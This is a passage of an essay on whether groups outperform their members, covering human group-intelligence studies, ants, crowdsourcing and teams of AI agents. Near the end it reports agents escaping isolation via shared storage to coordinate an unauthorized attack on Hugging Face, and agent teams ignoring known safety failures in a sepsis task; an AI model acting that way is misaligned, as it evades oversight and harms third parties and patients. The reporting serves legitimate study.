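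Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue more broadly that new ideas don't depend on any particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. They attribute new ideas to a "collective brain", a population whose members copy, combine and slightly improve what they learn from each other. Larger and better-connected populations should therefore be more inventive.

A group that could spare any one member can still depend heavily on how able its members are. If 20 scientists work on a problem independently, each with probability p of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

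| Group | At least one solves it | At least two solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scientists, each with a 20% chance | 98.8% | 93% |
| 19 scientists, each with a 20% chance | 98.6% | 92% |
| 20 scientists, each with a 2% chance | 33% | 6% |

Losing one scientist hardly matters in this example, and the same discovery usually happens twice. But the group fails two times in three if everyone becomes much less able. Repeated discoveries are therefore to be expected from many capable people and aren't evidence that ability doesn't matter.

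The studies of sudden deaths resemble the move from the first row to the second. In *Superstar Extinction*, 28 percent of the scientists in the combined sample of coauthors and their matches belonged to the same elite as the stars, and more than half had led a project with a major NIH grant. The coauthors' output fell by only 5 to 8 percent after a star died, but they still had their own ability and many other able colleagues. To learn about the third row, researchers have to compare whole groups of more and less able people, as they do when they give intelligence tests to groups.

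## What happens to a group when its members are less able or see only a fragment?

A researcher could test whether a group's success comes from its organization or its members' ability by keeping the rules the same and replacing the members with less able ones. The researcher could then keep the members and change the rules, for example by hiding most of the task from each person or forbidding them to talk. Nobody has done this to a laboratory or a whole scientific field, but psychologists, programmers and biologists have tried parts of the experiment on smaller tasks.

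### Do clever people make clever groups?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements to 40 groups of three people, and then to 152 groups of two to five.

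Groups that did well on one task did tend to do well on others, though only moderately. In the first study, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.28. If k tasks all correlate equally, at r, a single factor can account for this share of the differences in scores:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks this comes to 42 percent, close to the 43 percent that Woolley and colleagues found. Unrelated tasks would give 20 percent, or perhaps 28 percent by luck in a sample of this size. They called the factor collective intelligence, and it also predicted how well the groups played draughts against a computer. They then looked for what went with it:

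| Feature of the group | Correlation with collective intelligence | Share of differences it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 | 2% |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 | 4% |
| Share of women | 0.23 | 5% |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 | 7% |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 | 17% |

The groups behind these figures differed little in average ability, because the researchers formed them at random and high and low scores partly cancelled out. On a test where individuals have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 15/√3, or about 9 points. A weak correlation within that range seems to favour organization over ability, but it is little evidence about a group whose members are all far less able.

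Woolley and colleagues also gave an architectural design task to 63 people working alone, whose intelligence correlated with their results at 0.33. When groups did the task, the correlation with their average intelligence was 0.18, which wasn't statistically significant. With samples this small, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that working in a group makes individual ability less important.

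Social sensitivity is also an ability. People taking the test for it judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of that person's eyes. A group that does well because its members read each other well still depends on their abilities, which are separate from its formal rules.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Woolley was a co-author, so this isn't independent confirmation. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analyzed a data set of the same size and found that it fitted well with a hierarchy that has three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

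Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. Groups with more women did no better. Errors in the tests would weaken a correlation, but they can't explain a gap this large, because even if half the variation in both measures were error, correcting for it would raise Woolley's correlation of 0.15 only to 0.30. The choice of tasks may matter, and 312 people don't make very many groups.

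Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, questioned whether the evidence establishes a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Any such factor is hard to establish because a few bored groups that do badly at everything can make the scores on all the tasks rise and fall together. I think the dispute leaves open how much members' intelligence matters, even within the ordinary human range.

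### Ten minutes each

Another way to test organization is to use able members but show each of them only a small part of the problem. Ought, an American research organization, did this to study factored cognition, the solving of hard problems by splitting them into pieces that people can work on without knowing the context. It hoped eventually to use such methods to train and organize AI systems.

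*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a trial in which 103 programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen them. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In a total of 48 hours of work, the players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

The success rate was low partly because the players spread their time over 40 puzzles. Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per puzzle, and 15 puzzles got fewer than five turns. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans therefore say only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

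The longest relay, with 41 players over nearly seven hours, is more revealing. The players were writing a program to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 9876543210. The program recorded which digits each number contained, but one faulty line left out the first digit, so it would have treated 9876543210 as having no 9. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had only ten minutes to understand a stranger's program, whereas Hutchins's navigators had usually done the job before theirs.

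One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made more progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A programmer can write and check that test without knowing what it is for.

Ought also split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Seven to ten people worked on each set, usually with 90 seconds per piece. They could pass smaller questions to one another, which formed a tree of questions and answers. A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought had planned to have a person assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so software did it instead. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer the questions reliably with more practice and time, but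 suspected that it hadn't yet tested the hardest part of the problem.

In principle, small steps can add up to any calculation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with the lambda calculus, a tiny language that can express any computer program. After he had worked through two short expressions as a series of questions and answers, the software could reuse his answers to evaluate every other expression. Elkins already knew an exact procedure for evaluating expressions, but the people answering the SAT questions had no such procedure for understanding a passage of prose, so they had to invent a new way to divide up each question.

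Checking an argument may be easier to split up than producing one. Ought (2020) had participants judge single steps of arguments about film reviews, without seeing the review or the other steps. People did no better than chance at telling true overall claims from false ones when they saw no argument. The combined judgements of the separate steps were more accurate.

Longer arguments could still be a problem. Suppose that reviewers reject a bad step 70 percent of the time and a good step 10 percent of the time, and that one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument:

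| Length of argument | Chance of rejecting it if one step is bad | Chance of rejecting it if every step is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 80% | 41% |
| 20 steps | 96% | 88% |

With 20 steps, you learn almost nothing from a rejection. An organizer could ask several people to judge each step, but that wouldn't help if they all lacked the same piece of context.

### Work for a crowd

Online labour markets use similar methods for paid work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, includes Soylent, a word-processing tool that paid strangers to shorten a document. Some workers marked passages that could be shorter, others rewrote them, and a third group voted on the rewrites. Each worker needed to read only a small part of the text.

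This works because most sentences can lose a few words without affecting the next page. But a worker who cuts a definition from the second paragraph can't know that the ninth paragraph depends on it. The workers' tasks were also narrow, but doing them took broader ability, because the workers had to understand English well enough to see which words a sentence didn't need.

Turkomatic, another system, asked the crowd to plan the work as well as do it. According to notes posted on the study site 1Cademy (2021), workers sometimes found that a plan had already gone wrong and tried to fix it. Several were unhappy with the plan earlier workers had left them and emailed the researchers to suggest improvements. So some workers could see more of the problem than their task required, and the researchers concluded that the system should let motivated workers correct the plan.

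Workers with more skill can do more ambitious jobs. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired designers, programmers and other experts online and used software to manage the handoffs between them. These teams produced design prototypes, courses and animations in about half the working time of teams that managed themselves. This is good evidence that a planned structure can help skilled people who have never met.

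Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), however, reported serious trouble with such structures in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. They followed 22 workers in six teams developing websites. The workflows helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing the plan when the work didn't go as the planner had expected. For example, a programmer might discover that a feature in the approved design can't work. The programmer should then go back to the designer, but in a fixed sequence the designer has already finished and left.

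The crew that lost its gyrocompass could divide the new calculations among themselves, whereas workers with fixed assignments would have had to wait for a new plan. 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021) summarizes the researchers' advice as a balance between structure and flexibility. Case studies of six teams can show how a workflow hinders a team, but not how often it does, or whether the same workers would have done better without one.

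### Ants and people in the same maze

An ant is much less able than any human volunteer, but ants and people are both among the very few animals that carry large loads together. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had both species move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits, with the puzzle scaled to each species. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T through the first slit, is wrong.

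The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes ants working alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. Some human groups weren't allowed to speak or gesture and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. They could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants did.

Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* reports that the small groups of ants solved it about half the time and the large groups always did, given enough attempts. The human results went the other way when people couldn't talk:

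| People | Solved the puzzle in under 13 attempts |
|---|---|
| Alone | about 60% |
| In groups, allowed to talk | about 75% |
| In groups, not allowed to talk | about 17% |

People still did better than ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones.

Each ant seems to pull towards the nest for about ten seconds after taking hold of the load, and then mostly in whatever direction the load is already moving. Simulated ants that followed this rule performed much like real ones. The rule works better in large groups because each ant matters less. If one of seven ants pulling together reverses, the total force falls by two sevenths, or 29 percent. With 80 ants it falls by 2.5 percent. A large group therefore keeps going in one direction and slides along a wall until it finds an opening, while a small group wanders. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a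 short-term memory that belongs to the group.

The silent people used something like a majority vote. Sensors in the handles showed that the first few people to pull set the direction, and the others quickly joined in. Whether voting helps depends on how good the voters are. Suppose there are two possible moves and each person independently chooses one:

| Chance that one person picks the right move | Majority of 9 picks it | Majority of 25 picks it |
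|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 85% |
| 40% | 27% | 15% |

A group following the same rule does better than its members when most of them would be right alone, and worse when most would be wrong. This puzzle has a tempting wrong move at almost every stage. People also seem to have chosen what they expected the others to choose, which would make the problem worse. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that people struggle to agree because each of them understands the puzzle and has a different plan.

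Talking improved the groups' performance greatly, but only to about the level of their average member, not their best one, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Dreyer and colleagues think these groups informally chose leaders but weren't good at recognizing who was most competent. The experiment also gave them little time to plan and no pencil and paper, so it leaves out much of what makes human groups effective.

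### What evolution had already done

The ants' success is the best evidence in these studies that a group can solve a problem without its members understanding it. But natural selection had already supplied the rule, the goal and the way of communicating. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) explains that newly attached ants can lead because they know where the nest is, and that ants constantly let go and make room for others. The group therefore keeps getting fresh information about the nest's location, which is the only information it needs.

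*Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* found that a team of ants carrying a load was well suited to following a single newcomer that was informed only briefly. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, ants of the same species carried a silicone ring, which the researchers had stored with cat food to make it attractive, through a maze of randomly scattered cubes. These ants normally carry food home around obstacles, so the kind of task was familiar even though the T-shaped load was new to them.

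Only about 1 percent of the roughly 15,000 ant species carry heavy loads together, so having many simple members isn't enough by itself. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants use the same rule whatever the shape of the maze. If a puzzle required the ants to carry the load away from the nest for several minutes, adding more ants would probably make the group perform worse, because all the newcomers would pull the wrong way.

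### Which tasks survive?

Losing the overview does the least harm when someone can state each piece of a task completely and check it without the rest. The prime-number test had such pieces, and so does Simon's faulty safe, where each dial clicks at its correct setting. Splitting up the work does much more harm when errors lie in how the pieces fit together, or when doing the work changes people's idea of what they should be making. The relay and the website teams both suggest this pattern, but the relay was exploratory and had no proper comparison group, so I trust the pattern more than the relay's numbers.

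The evidence about ability is thinner. Large groups of ants can succeed without understanding when a fixed rule suits the task and there is time for many failed attempts. Research often meets neither condition, because nobody has a rule for a new problem and a failed attempt can take years. The tests on human groups involved far more participants, but they compared ordinary people with others who were only slightly more able. No study here tested whether good organization could compensate when members much less able than usual faced a new and complicated task.

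## Can teams of AI systems do together what none can do alone?

AI researchers can copy a language model and put each copy under different rules, which psychologists can't do with a volunteer. They can give the same job to one copy and then to a team of copies, so that any difference in the results comes from the organization and not from the members. Team members are usually agents, AI systems that work towards a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser.

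### General capability from a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, even though no single agent has it. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and traces it partly to Drexler's idea of bounded services.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A asks Agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and other figures from the filings, and Agent D writes code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The team can analyse a company's finances, which no member could do alone.

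Agent A has to know what belongs in a financial report, whom to ask for it, and whether the pieces agree. It is unclear from the example how general A must be to do this. Tomašev and colleagues think a network could become generally capable quite suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, which suggests that much of the ability might lie in the orchestrator. But they think this could also happen without one, if agents found and borrowed each other's skills.

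Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social. In their view, the Sumerian system of grain accounts was more intelligent than a scribe who kept them, because he didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy. They also describe language models that write out arguments between several points of view while reasoning through a problem. Encouraging these arguments made the models more accurate.

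Both examples involve members with general intelligence. The scribe was narrow by training but could have learned another trade, and a model that debates itself is still one broadly capable model.

On both views, the network may be a general system that needs governing, even if each agent seems safe alone. Tomašev and colleagues would keep markets of agents separate from the open internet and monitor them for signs of new collective abilities. Evans and colleagues want institutions with defined roles, like the judge and attorneys in a courtroom, and AI systems that check one another. If they are right, limiting each service wouldn't be enough to limit what the services can do together.

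### Coders, writers and coordinators

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use a small imaginary economy to explain how a group can outperform its members. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. If a firm's average scores are a and b, its competence is

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower score, which is appropriate here because good code is of limited use with an unreadable manual. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

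Output also depends on the number of workers, m, and their average score for coordination, c:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the burden of coordinating more people, which keeps growing if c is below 1. Coders and writers score 0.75 for coordination, which makes six the best size for a firm. The model also has two coordinators, who score only 1 each for coding and writing but 0.97 for coordination.

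| Workers | Total output |
|---|---|
| Six coders in one firm and six writers in another | 59.5 |
| The same twelve people in two mixed firms | 165.3 |
| The two mixed firms with a coordinator added to each | 182.0 |
| The two mixed firms with another coder and another writer instead | about 192 |

The coordinators raise total output by 10 percent, although output per worker falls from 13.8 to 13.0. The last row applies the same formula to firms of six and eight people, a case that Imas and colleagues don't discuss. Two more specialists would have added more than the two coordinators did, so the coordinators are valuable here partly because there are no more specialists to hire.

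The model assumes that coordinating skill is separate from skill at the tasks, and it doesn't test whether coordinating requires general intelligence. A real coordinator who could barely read code might not notice that a program's manual describes last month's version.

In the model, if c rose above 1, output per worker would keep growing with the size of the firm, and one enormous firm could outproduce any number of small ones. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually reach that point, since copies of a model can pass each other their complete working notes and don't need to compete for promotion. They think current models are still fairly poor at coordinating.

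### When do more agents help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same total computing budget. The results for two of the tasks could hardly be more different:

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in the game Minecraft |
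|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% |
| Separate agents whose answers are simply put together | about 55% | 17% |
| Agents that debate one another | 61% | 33% |
| An orchestrator with several workers | 63% | 28% |
| An orchestrator with workers who also talk to each other | 60% | 35% |

In the financial task, a single agent followed one line of research at a time and covered too few subjects. In a team, one agent could look at news and regulation while another read company filings and a third studied the firm's operations. These subjects are nearly independent, so the orchestrator could combine the findings at the end.

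One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a stone wall. A single agent did this in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check which materials were available and a third make the wall. Every agent could see the materials, so the second agent's job was unnecessary. The messages between agents also used computing that a single agent could have spent on the task.

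The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also puts teams at a disadvantage. A company willing to pay for ten agents doesn't have to give each a tenth of the computing. Even so, extra computing wouldn't make the second agent's job in the Minecraft example any more useful.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This threshold is rough because it comes from a statistical model of only six sets of tasks, and they treat the effect behind it as suggestive once they account for that small number. Single models have improved considerably since the study, in which the best models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the pattern holds, many of the tasks on which teams helped in the study may no longer need a team.

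In one of their smaller experiments, they combined strong and weak models from the same company in different roles on a web-research task. For all three companies tested, teams with strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers under a strong one. This is evidence against the idea that the orchestrator, which integrates the team's work, must be its most capable member. But even the weak models, such as GPT-5 nano, were general language models, so the experiment didn't test an orchestrator capable of only a narrow range of tasks. Web research may also need less planning than most projects.

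In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. Some failures came from badly specified roles or tasks, some from agents withholding or ignoring information, and some from inadequate checking. For example, an agent reviewing a chess program checked that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

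The models in that study are old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But Cemri and colleagues improved some results by redesigning the team while keeping the same model, so the model's ability wasn't the only problem.

### Whose job is it to check the whole?

More capable members don't necessarily make a better team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of one manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model.

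The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases.

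Teams sacrificed far more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another of the study's tasks.

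Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. An agent that had written one module often didn't test the finished program on patients. When agents in a team discovered that the program was missing sick people, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's. The people who navigated Mars Climate Orbiter also noticed that something was wrong, but nobody was required to resolve it.

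Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's modules didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one coder responsible for safety, with permission to change any file.

This safety lead needed responsibility for the whole program and the authority to repair it, but it didn't need to be more intelligent than the other coders, which were the same model. It could use that authority only because it could understand modules it hadn't written. An agent that could write only one kind of module would probably have been useless in the role, whatever its instructions.

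### A million steps without a mistake

Good organization can also compensate for unreliable members if the task divides into steps that they usually get right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, language models working alone had usually failed with more than five or six disks.

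Meyerson and colleagues used fresh agents for every move. Each agent received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers from several agents until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

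Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The chance of getting all s moves right is then

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If each vote is 99 percent accurate, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 2 votes | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 34% |
| 4 votes | 99% |

One more vote makes a mistake on any given move about 99 times less likely. The small model in the actual experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, was wrong only about once in 1,000 times, so a lead of three was enough for it to complete the puzzle without a mistake.

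As with the people who moved the T-shaped load in silence, voting helps only if most of the agents would choose the right move. Errors in the experiment weren't completely independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The researchers chose how to divide the task, making each move one step, and put the strategy in every agent's instructions. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they could find one, though the researchers point out that language models often suggest the same strategy when nobody provides one. In a preliminary version, agents divided long multiplication problems into smaller ones themselves, with results that Meyerson and colleagues call promising.

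A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, so no step requires general intelligence once somebody has the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues hope that large real problems will divide similarly, so that many small models, each with a limited view of the problem, could do work that would otherwise need a few powerful ones. They acknowledge that for some important problems such a division may not exist or may be too hard to find.

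### Proteins and fluids

In research, language models can do the integrating while narrower tools do much of the technical work. James Zou's group at Stanford University and their colleagues developed the Virtual Lab, a system that designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against newer variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. One language-model agent acted as the principal investigator, others as specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and another criticized their work. The agents discussed the project in written meetings and decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones.

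The agents also chose the tools and wrote code to connect them. A program called ESM suggested mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each nanobody would fit the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. The project produced 92 designs, and two looked especially promising in laboratory tests. Human researchers set the goal, gave the agents some guidance and did the experiments.

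AlphaFold-Multimer can predict the structure of a protein complex, but it lacks the capacity to assess whether nanobodies are a sensible response to a new variant. It was still essential, because a language model reasoning in words couldn't have predicted the structures nearly as well. The agents playing the specialists, by contrast, were general models instructed to behave like an immunologist or a biologist, so they could follow each other's arguments.

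It is harder to tell what integrated the work in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent. The agents may have combined thousands of partial results or, like Kitcher's chemists, tried thousands of approaches separately until one worked.

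Coordination may have played a limited part. Imas and colleagues cite an interview, given nine days after the proof came out, in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to coordination between agents and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long time. Imas and colleagues also report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents that train together easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the job. Brown's figure is an informal estimate for many results, so the share for this proof could be quite different.

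The origin of the plan is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer has checked the proof, but that can't settle who thought of the method. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a large part of the idea, as they did for the Towers of Hanoi.

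Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026) expect that almost anyone may eventually be able to afford a run like this one as computing gets cheaper. They also list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The agents in these groups already have general intelligence when they join, so success wouldn't confirm the patchwork hypothesis.

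Agents don't always need an organizer. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. Imas and colleagues report that the agents exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This fits the suggestion that a network could develop new abilities without an orchestrator and without anyone noticing at first. Many of the messages were based on a false belief about how the test would grade the agents, which shows that agents can coordinate effectively while being wrong about what they are doing.

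### Teams made only of narrow parts

All of these agents were language models, which are much broader than a chess program. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that real specialists should do better than one general model. Suppose a model learns from N examples that can vary in D independent ways. Its error falls roughly as N^(−1/D), which is very slow if D is large. If the examples come from K separate tasks, each varying in only d ways, a team with one specialist per task has an error of roughly K × N^(−1/d).

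With a billion examples, 10 tasks, D = 20 and d = 4, the general model's error is about 0.35 and the specialists' is about 0.06, ignoring constants. The calculation assumes something already sends every problem to the right specialist. It also assumes the general model can't learn to separate the tasks, although the translation system Drexler cited did something similar inside one network.

Other researchers think coordination, which this calculation takes for granted, is the hard part. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) argues that language models already hold most of the necessary patterns but lack a layer that selects the relevant ones, checks the reasoning, keeps track of earlier commitments and decides when to stop.

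Some systems made only of narrow parts have covered a surprisingly wide range of subjects. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined more than 100 techniques for analysing questions, searching texts and scoring possible answers. Some checked whether a date made sense, while others checked whether an answer was the right type of thing, such as a city or a person. The part that combined the scores was narrow too, since it was a statistical model that had learned from old questions how much weight to give each one.

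Watson could answer questions about history, geography, science and films, and even some that involved puns. No part of it could have done this alone, so narrow parts did achieve something broad together. But Watson was broad only in its subjects, because every task was a short clue with a short answer. About 20 researchers had spent several years dividing that task into parts and making the parts work together. When IBM tried to turn Watson into an adviser for cancer doctors, people had to do much of that work again, and the results were disappointing.
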